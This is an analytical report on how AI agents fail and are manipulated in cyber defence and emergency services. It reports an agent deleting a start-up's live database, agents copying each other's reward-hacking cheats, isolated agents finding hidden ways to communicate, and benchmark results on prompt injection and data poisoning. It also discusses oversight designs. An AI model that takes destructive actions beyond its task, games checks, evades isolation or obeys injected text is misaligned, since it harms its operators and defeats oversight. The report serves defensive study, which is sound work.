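Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, had been working on a problem in a test copy of the system. It deleted the data with a single command to the cloud provider Railway, without checking whether the command would reach the live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

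TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface let one command delete the data without confirmation. The backups were stored in the same place as the live data, so the command deleted both. The agent also had access to far more than the test copy. Futurism quotes Crane rejecting in advance the reply that he should have used a better model, since PocketOS had used the best one on sale and given it explicit safety rules. Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

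Crane's explanation is persuasive, although Crane is a customer who chose the permissions and so has some interest in blaming the supplier. The safety rules were only text instructions to the model, and the backups could not survive the kind of accident they were meant to protect against. Ordinary software can fail similarly, as when the missing map area in Los Angeles caused an evacuation warning to go to the whole county.

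Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, 622 of them about destructive actions. It rates 121 of the incidents as severe and most of the rest as minor or negligible. The reports are unverified, and an AI model sorted them. People also rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection cannot show what share of tasks go wrong.

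### Errors that build up over many steps

A small error rate matters more in a long task. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one failure ruins the task, the probability of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. Ten steps would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. To succeed 90 per cent of the time over 100 steps, the agent would need a reliability of about 99.9 per cent per step, which means making a tenth as many errors.

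The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its mistakes. If it corrects nine out of ten before they do any harm, its effective reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step. Current models must be doing something like this, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network even though the task took hours. But an attacker can usually try again after a failed step, whereas an agent that disconnects the wrong hospital server has already caused harm by the time it notices.

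The calculation also treats errors as independent, but one error often leads to another. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about AI in incident response, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation with further actions based on it. For example, an agent might restart a failing service when the fault is in the database behind it. The restart would add to the load on the database and slow the service further, which the agent could treat as a reason to restart more machines.

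When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks go wrong but the failures are worse. If an agent makes an average of one error per 100 steps and its errors are independent, about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks will contain no errors. If errors occur at the same average rate but always in groups of ten, about 90 per cent of tasks will contain none, and each of the others will contain at least ten. An agency that judged agents only by how many tasks succeeded would prefer the one with clustered errors, which might be more dangerous to leave unattended.

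### Errors that spread between agents

Agents that share a record of their work can copy one another's bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see their teammates' submissions and could cheat to pass an automated check.

When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to copy. Examples of cheating had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, although agents in this experiment rarely did so when working alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

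Cheats spread even when they were rejected. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Even with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a different problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record.

A security team could have the same problem if one agent began closing alarms without investigating them. The shared history would show these closures as successful cases, and other agents might copy them. Vaid's results suggest that a supervisor who overturns the closures should also remove them from the records other agents read. The experiments concern cheating, so they are less direct evidence about honest mistakes. But an agent reading another agent's finished work may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a good result.

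Isolating agents from one another would prevent this if the isolation held. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cyber test. OpenAI researchers said at a conference covered by Scientific American that when the company removed the agents' means of communication, the agents found another.

### When safeguards share a weakness

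Owners often respond to unreliable agents by adding checks. Suppose that three checks each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.1 per cent of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If half of each check's misses instead share one cause, such as a gap in the training of a model that all three use, all three checks fail together in about 5 per cent of cases, or 50 times the earlier figure. The remaining misses are independent and coincide so rarely that they add almost nothing to the total.

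| Share of misses with a common cause | All three checks miss | With a fourth similar check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in ten | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Adding a fourth check helps a great deal when the checks miss errors independently, but hardly at all when many of the misses share a cause. An owner would do better to replace one of the existing checks with a different kind of check than to add another, for example by using a fixed rule or a person who looks at the original evidence.

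The same arithmetic applies to a country whose defenders all use one model. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have an agent that misses 10 per cent of the kinds of intrusion. If the misses are independent, each kind gets past about 100 organisations, and the other 900 can warn them. If half the misses come from a blind spot in a shared model, 5 per cent of the kinds get past all 1,000 organisations, so none can warn the others. Each of the other kinds gets past only about 53. The average is 100 in both cases, so a government that looked only at the average would not see the difference.

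If many organisations' agents run on the same model, a false alarm could do as much damage as an intruder. Suppose the model misclassifies a routine update to a popular program as malicious. Within the same few minutes, agents in hospitals, banks and power companies could all isolate the machines that installed it. In November 2026, one hidden defect disabled most of the gateways behind Microsoft's email. A shared model could carry such a defect across organisations that otherwise have nothing in common.

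The numbers here are invented, and the real overlap between agents' errors could be smaller or larger than half. Giving copies of one model local data and different instructions would make their errors overlap less. Buying models from several suppliers should help more, but it may not make the errors independent. In AISI's study of cheating, all five models, which came from two companies, showed the same general fault, though not necessarily on the same tasks. If one model is much better than its rivals, using several would give the country more ordinary failures but a smaller chance of failing everywhere at once.

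### How much models differ

How often an agent cheats or guesses depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's cheating test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats, and averages the share of runs in which it cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8 per cent of runs. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

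The ranges of uncertainty are wide enough that small gaps between the leading models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate on this test could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. Neither the uncertainty nor this commercial interest casts much doubt on the gap between 1 per cent and 60 per cent.

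Artificial Analysis, another testing company, asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often each one gives a wrong answer instead of replying that it does not know. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

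| Model | Runs with cheating | Guessing when it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% | 4% (Argon), 11% (Carbon) |

These percentages leave out the questions a model answers correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 per cent of all questions right and guessed on 11 per cent of the rest, so it gave wrong answers to about 5 questions in every 100. A model with the same knowledge and a 50 per cent guessing rate would have given 21 wrong answers.

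The two rankings are nearly opposite. The OpenAI models cheat least and guess most, while the Gemini 4 models guess much less but cheat more often. A team choosing an agent to change firewall settings might care most about cheating, while an emergency office using one to answer questions about roads and shelters has more reason to worry about guessing. Neither can rely on a general claim that a model is safe.

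### How far these failures carry over

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that such tests should be taken seriously because cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about higher-stakes work. Some evidence supports this. Vaid found that cheating carried over to new tasks, and Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But these experiments did not involve real security or emergency work. The tests also give agents many chances to misbehave, and AISI has seen no clear sign of activity like its July incident outside testing.

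The evidence applies best to cyber defence. Agents that repair code or contain intrusions run on the same kinds of model as the agents in these incidents, use similar tools and work on live systems. A containment agent with permissions as broad as the PocketOS agent's could make a mistake just as quickly. Cyber Shield's planned "red" agents would be the closest match to AISI's evaluation, although their owners could decide in advance what the agents can reach.

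Most AI in emergency work still only informs people, so it has few chances to delete anything or exceed its authority. The more immediate danger is that it will guess when facts are missing, because disasters destroy the gauges, phone lines and roads that supply them. Wrong guesses are also harder to undo. PocketOS could recover data from its cloud provider, but a flood agency that sends boats to the wrong valley loses hours of rescue time. General tests of factual knowledge are a poor guide to this risk, since an emergency agent would rely mainly on live feeds. An agency would learn more by cutting off a river gauge during an exercise and seeing whether the agent reports the missing data or guesses the reading.

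## How agents are deliberately manipulated

An attacker can cause many of the same failures on purpose. Nobody had tricked the agents in AISI's July 2026 incident, but an attacker may be able to steer an agent by writing text that it reads, corrupting its records or taking over one of its tools. An attacker can also fake signs of danger so that a cautious defender shuts down its own services.

### Why agents are exposed

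Agents are useful because they read material that their owners have no time to read, such as emails, web pages and reports from the public. Adversaries can write some of that material, and a language model does not firmly separate it from its owner's instructions. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains this problem by comparing it with an older one, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025).

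SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, someone enters a command where a website expects data, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database doesn't run data as commands. A language model has no such separation. It receives its owner's instructions and the material it is examining as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can mark the outside material and train the model to give it less weight, which makes manipulation less likely to succeed but does not rule it out.

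David C describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into acting on their behalf. The possible damage depends on what the program is allowed to do. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text an agent reads could use every tool the agent has.

Cyber defence agents are more exposed to manipulation than most. A triage agent examines suspicious emails, files that intruders have left behind and logs of what attackers sent, whereas an agent that books meetings may rarely receive a hostile message. The triage agent also needs to search widely, and if it carries out containment, it must be able to disable accounts and isolate machines. ASD's ACSC warns that an attacker could use a phishing email to make an agent that monitors email download malicious software.

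### Prompt injection

A security agent that follows an injected instruction may close a genuine alarm, send confidential records to an outsider or isolate a healthy server.

The most widely used measurements come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with AISI, AISI's American counterpart and several AI developers. It has 37 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injection to try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking or destroying data. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions, favouring those that worked on several models.

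Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that a single attempt against the model succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0 per cent of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent for most of the others. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose which results to publish and does not know whether the other companies' models had extra safeguards switched on.

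Persistence helps the attacker, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. In July's results, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), one attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

or 38 per cent. The measured rate was 20.0 per cent, so some scenarios probably resist nearly every attempt while others give way quickly. An attacker who finds one of the weak ones can keep using it.

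Scores on a fixed set of attacks also go out of date. Claude Opus 5's 15-attempt rate rose from 2.0 per cent in July to 4.8 per cent in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed which filters were on during the test, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Tests are harder to pass when the attacker adapts. Gray Swan trains attacking software against older Claude models on a set of scenarios, then gives it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against newer models. Anthropic runs the browsing test itself. In that test, the attacker gets only 10 attempts per scenario and reuses attacks developed against an older model.

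| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, added safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

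The added safeguards inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For browsing, a second filter blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an equally good browsing result for Claude Opus 5, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. The headline is too generous, because even no successful attacks in 110 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3 per cent, and attacks designed for an older model are weak evidence of how the new one would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

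The coding results are the most relevant to cyber defence, where agents also work with code and system commands. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker highly permissive because real attackers do not know exactly how their target has set up its agent and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. But a well-funded attacker could buy the same products and practise on them first.

Those results also show a problem particular to defenders. When a filter detects a request that could help with hacking, it passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64 per cent of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Ordinary security work can look like hacking to such a filter, so a security team could choose the newest model and often get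 the older one. Anthropic planned to relax these filters for vetted organisations, which should help. On the fixed benchmark, however, attacks succeeded about as often when Fable 5.1 answered directly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models tested, which matters if the manipulator is an insider.

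Other developers publish less. VentureBeat noted early in 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no figures on how its defences hold up under sustained attack. The testing company Promptfoo had found that jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules, succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 78.5 per cent of cases over several turns of conversation, up from a baseline of 4.3 per cent. Because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, these results are only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

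Even a very low rate can be too high for an agent that reads hostile material all day. Suppose that an agent reads 1,000 messages containing injections and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, at least one will work with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. The attacker does not need to choose a target either, since the same email can go to a thousand organisations.

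### Whether prompt injection can be removed

David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection was. He tells organisations to distrust products that promise to stop it, and not to use a language model if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

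Bruce Schneier goes further on Schneier on Security, calling prevention impossible in the general case, although he thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. A reader replied that the paper Schneier linked to concerns jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might separate instructions from data. The objection is reasonable, because David C's argument also depends on how current models work. But defenders can only buy existing models, and the NCSC's cautious wording fits the evidence on those well. Known attacks now succeed far less often, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios with safeguards on.

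David C worries that organisations will repeat the history of SQL injection. The technique was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into websites without protecting them. Safer methods became the default only after a decade of data theft.

### Data poisoning

Prompt injection works while an agent is reading the text that contains it, whereas data poisoning can affect decisions months later, in cases the attacker did not tamper with directly. The poisoned data does not need to contain an instruction, since a false fact is enough if the agent relies on it.

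An attacker can target a model's training data or an organisation's own records. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but corrupting it took no more poisoned documents. The fault was harmless and made the models produce nonsense when their input contained a certain phrase.

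The best current models are probably much larger, and their developers train them further before release, so 250 documents might not be enough to corrupt them in a more dangerous way. But the result weakens the assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of a huge training dataset.

Attackers can also tamper with an organisation's own records, which are a smaller target than training data, and the changes take effect without retraining the agent. A security agent that consults past cases could dismiss an intruder's activity if its records already label similar activity as harmless. A relief agent could send families to a closed shelter if somebody has altered its list of shelters. The agent's behaviour would not seem odd, because it would be using its records as intended.

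The main protection is to record where each item came from, who changed it and when. Staff who find one false entry can then remove everything else from the same source. ASD's ACSC also recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that its owner can restore one known to work well. This helps only if the owner knows when the poisoning began, because a backup made afterwards contains the same false entries.

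### Compromised tools and identities

An agent can also have sound instructions and data but use a tool that an attacker controls. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and payments. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to it and gains the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because they list every change under the agent's identity.

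Some attackers publish malicious tools under names resembling those of legitimate ones. The agencies also warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An agent relies partly on the description to decide which tool to use, whereas a human buyer might be suspicious of a tool that advertises itself too strongly.

Agents identify themselves to other systems with digital keys or tokens, and a thief who steals one can act as the agent. In August 2025, intruders stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that the company Salesloft sells to sales teams, and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's investigators said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Customers had connected the agent to their records, and the tokens gave the same access to anyone who held them, so the intruders did not have to deceive the AI model.

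ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any agent not on it. Tools should come from an approved list that specifies both name and version. Systems should also check an agent's permission at each request. If they check only when the agent starts, an attacker who takes it over later can keep using an approval that is no longer appropriate.

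These measures would limit the damage from a theft like the one at Salesloft, especially if keys expire quickly. They do little against prompt injection, because a valid key shows which agent made a request, and an agent acting on an attacker's text still has a valid key.

### False signals that provoke a defender

An attacker who cannot break into a hospital may still be able to harm it by faking an alarm convincing enough that the hospital's automatic containment system disconnects it.

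The containment rule given earlier shows why this can work. In the invented network, the best triage system passed on 19 real alarms and 12 false ones, so about 60 per cent were real. Isolating the hospital server was worthwhile above 29 per cent. Suppose that an attacker now creates 100 false alarms good enough to get through triage. The share that is real falls to

19 ÷ (19 + 12 + 100) ≈ 0.15

or 15 per cent, and isolating the server costs more than it saves. An agent that still used the old figure of 60 per cent would isolate it anyway. Past accuracy is a poor guide once an opponent can choose what the agent sees.

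The threshold for an office workstation was only 0.4 per cent, so isolating one is still worthwhile. But the agent applies the rule to each machine separately, and isolating a hundred at once could stop a whole department. An owner can cap the number of machines an agent may isolate in an hour. An intruder might then use up the cap with false alarms before starting the real attack, so staff should step in as soon as the agent reaches it.

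Attackers can also use false alarms to drain a defender's resources. ASD's ACSC warns of "sponge" attacks, which make an agent waste computing power or paid requests to other services. At the 11 cents per alert measured in the triage study, investigating 100,000 forged alarms would cost $11,000 and delay work on genuine ones.

### The railway bridge hoax

The same weakness exists wherever a public service stops in response to a credible warning. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture spread on social media that appeared to show a partly collapsed railway bridge in Lancaster.

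Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services. It happened too late at night to affect most passengers. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that the bridge reopened at about 2 a.m. The same picture at 8 a.m. would probably have delayed many more people.

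1News calls the picture a "suspected" AI image, but the rail minister, Lord Hendy, told Parliament that AI had generated it. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) classes the hoax as an AI incident because it caused real disruption, even though the damage was fake. People decided to stop the trains, with no AI agent involved.

Hendy (2025) explained in a written answer, *Railways*, that Network Rail had treated the picture like any unconfirmed report from the public. It stopped trains and sent staff to look, while checking the claim against drivers' reports, CCTV and the sensors that monitor structures.

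Stopping the trains was a sensible response to a false report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small earthquake damages a given bridge once in 1,000 times, and that a picture of the damage is 50 times as likely to appear if the damage is real. The picture then raises the probability of damage from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is easily enough to justify stopping trains for an hour. If CCTV then shows an intact bridge, and such footage is 100 times as likely when the bridge is intact, the probability falls to about 0.05 per cent and trains can run again.

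Ten people reposting the picture would not change these odds, because reposts add no new observation. The figure of 50 also depends on how hard pictures are to fake. If anyone can make a convincing fake in a minute, such a picture may appear almost as often when there is no damage as when there is, and the picture alone should have little effect on the decision. A service that stops for every picture would be easy to disrupt repeatedly, so checking quickly matters as much as being cautious.

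### False rescue requests and planted web pages

A dispatch agent would face a harder version of the problem because it has to choose between requests. Suppose a flooded town has 40 boats and 200 rescue requests, 20 of them false. If the agent assigns boats at random, about 4 will go to false requests. If it ranks requests by how urgent they sound, and the false ones sound most urgent, 20 boats, or half the fleet, will go to false requests.

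The agent can check a request by having someone call back, comparing the caller's location with the flood map or looking for other reports from the same street. But real victims may lose their phone signal after one message, and a person stranded alone has no neighbours to confirm the request. Strict checks would therefore penalise districts with poor phone coverage, which already send fewer reports. An agency could instead use the checks to decide what to send first, such as a drone or a nearby volunteer, and send a boat immediately if a delay could be fatal.

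Planting a false web page is easier than making a false emergency call, because a caller has to answer questions. ASD's ACSC points out that web search brings outside text into the material an agent works from, and that this text can carry hidden instructions. A page can also be wrong about which road is open. In the first hours of a disaster, there may be few reliable pages about a particular street, so little may contradict a planted one. An agent that advises the public on routes and shelters should therefore take that information from the agency's own records, and use the open web only to find information for staff to check.

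### Separating reading from acting

The NCSC wants designers to rely mainly on ordinary software that restricts what an agent can do. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open confidential files.

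Applied literally, the rule would stop a security agent from ever containing an intrusion, because the agent's evidence comes from intruders. A practical compromise is to separate the roles that ASD's ACSC calls "Reader" and "Actuator", much as PocketAgents, described earlier, does with its list of permitted actions.

Such a list rules out actions like sending files to a stranger, but an attacker can still mislead the reading agent about the facts. The agent may report a healthy server as infected, and the acting component would then follow its rules and isolate that server. The agent may also report an infected server as healthy, which is worse for the defender and harder to prevent.

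Least privilege restricts an agent's access to limit what an attacker can make it do. But an intruder often wants the agent to close an alarm without acting on it, which requires no unusual permission. A security team can reduce this risk by using fixed rules to send certain alarms to a person regardless of what the agent concludes, and by rechecking a random sample of the alarms it closed.

David C considers filters for known malicious phrases a weak defence because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. He has more confidence in monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed or refused actions may reveal one in progress. If the agent stops after the first few of these, the attacker gets far fewer than the 200 attempts allowed in Gray Swan's tests. This approach works poorly if the attacker has already practised elsewhere, or if the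 attack leads the agent to a wrong conclusion without causing any failed actions.

### Tracing and corroborating evidence

An agent's report is easier to check if each claim can be traced to a source. ASD's ACSC wants agents to show where the important parts of an answer came from and to consider how far each source can be trusted. Readers can then tell a claim based on one anonymous post from one based on a sensor the agency owns. However, tracing a claim to its source does not show that the claim is true, and a trusted account may have been stolen.

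Before taking a disruptive action, the agent needs a second source that the same attacker could not easily control. In Lancaster, CCTV and the bridge's sensors met this condition, but reposts of the picture did not. For a hospital server, network traffic might raise the alarm and software on the server might confirm it. But an intruder who controls the server could make that software report nothing wrong, so a clean result should not override strong evidence from other sources.

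ASD's ACSC suggests requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. The agents' agreement adds little protection if one injection could mislead them all, so each agent should work from a different source.

How long to wait for confirmation depends on how much harm or disruption the action would cause. Network Rail could stop trains first and check afterwards because restarting them was easy. Evacuating a hospital because of one picture could kill patients, so an agency should check first unless the danger is minutes away. If the disaster has destroyed the cameras and sensors that could confirm the picture, somebody has to go and look.

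## Dividing authority between people and agents

An organisation that uses agents has to decide which actions they may take alone. Checking an agent's work can catch mistakes, bias and manipulation, but it takes time, which may be short during an intrusion or a flood. The same agent can have more freedom for some actions than for others.

### Three arrangements

Under approval, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. Under supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under preset limits, the agent may take certain actions alone, and people check the records afterwards.

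The right arrangement depends on how soon the action must happen, how easily someone can undo it and how much harm a wrong action would do. The table applies these criteria to a hospital's security agent and a flood agency's dispatch agent.

| Agent | Action | Time available | If the action is wrong | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital security | Isolate one office workstation | Seconds to minutes | One person loses a computer until staff reconnect it | Preset limits |
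| Hospital security | Disable 30 office accounts | Minutes | A department stops work until staff restore the accounts | Supervision |
| Hospital security | Disconnect the patient-record server | Minutes | Treatment may be delayed | Approval |
| Flood dispatch | Send a drone to check a rescue request | Minutes | The agency wastes a flight | Preset limits |
| Flood dispatch | Redirect a boat already on its way | Minutes | A family waits longer, but the boat can turn back | Supervision |
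| Flood dispatch | Send a town an evacuation warning | Minutes to hours | People may be hurt leaving and may ignore the next warning | Approval |

The patient-record server is the hardest case, because both waiting and acting could hurt patients. The hospital should decide in advance what the agent may do if nobody answers its request. It might let the agent block the server's internet connection but not its connection to the wards, which would hinder the intruder until someone arrives.

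Supervision works only if a person can notice a mistake in time. If a supervisor needs five minutes to react, an agent that isolates ten machines a minute will cut off 50 before the supervisor can stop it. Limiting the agent to one machine a minute reduces that to five. In AISI's July incident, staff stopped every run within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the problem had begun three days earlier.

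For preset limits, Yazdinejad and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope". It lists the actions an agent may take, the equipment it may never alter, how long it may act before a person must renew its authority, and a safe state to return to if something fails. The agent must also hand over to a person if any one of four conditions holds:

t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

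Here t is elapsed time, externality is the likely effect on other organisations, and T and the three τ values are thresholds that operators and regulators set. The confidence condition is the weakest of the four, because a model can be very confident but wrong. A fixed list of connections shared with neighbouring companies would be a more reliable trigger. Yazdinejad and colleagues would judge the thresholds by how often the agent escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate when it should.

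### The cost of approving everything

Suppose that an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to review each one:

1,000 × 3 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

This would take more than six people a full working day without breaks. One person working eight hours would have about 29 seconds per action, which is enough to read a summary but not to check the evidence behind it.

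The organisation could require human approval only for the actions that matter most. If 900 of the 1,000 actions are easy to undo and fall within preset limits, reviewing the other 100 takes five hours. Checking a random 5 per cent of the 900 afterwards takes another two and a quarter hours, so one person could do both in a day.

Approval is also worth less if reviewers miss mistakes. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 actions are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of them prevent 25 mistakes in 50 hours. Reviewers who usually agree with the agent and catch only a tenth prevent five, at a cost of ten hours each. (All these numbers are invented.)

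### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Experiments have found it in military and emergency decisions, sometimes when the machine's advice was worthless.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested more than 500 people in simulated drone missions. Participants briefly saw pictures of targets, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer more often than not. Their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. The participants were students and online volunteers, so trained soldiers might do better.

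Knowing a little about AI may make automation bias worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course might therefore leave staff overconfident in the system.

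The most useful experiment on emergencies is reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), by Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, the decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The bias disappeared when the AI only flagged a risk of violence, without recommending a response.

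In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), all 26 participants followed a robot when a smoke alarm went off, even though half of them had seen the same robot guide them badly a few minutes before. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people under pressure may disregard recent evidence that a machine is unreliable.

The evidence from security work is less direct. Analysts in Microsoft's email trial tended to accept a wrong all-clear, but the university's analysts, who knew their network well, often overruled their agent. People can also trust a machine too little, which may be why alerts did not clearly help the Copenhagen dispatchers.

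In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer such errors if they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance (*Accountability and automation bias*). Participants in the drone experiment recorded their own judgement first and still changed their minds, so that common suggestion was not enough there. Presenting a finding without a recommended action looks like the most promising change for an emergency control room, because it worked for professionals as well as the public.

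### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, count at least 157 dead. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved.

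The forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times as many as had been possible before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

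American press reports in September, summarised by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, said Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The site had been listed as a military facility years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

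Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the company also says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing.

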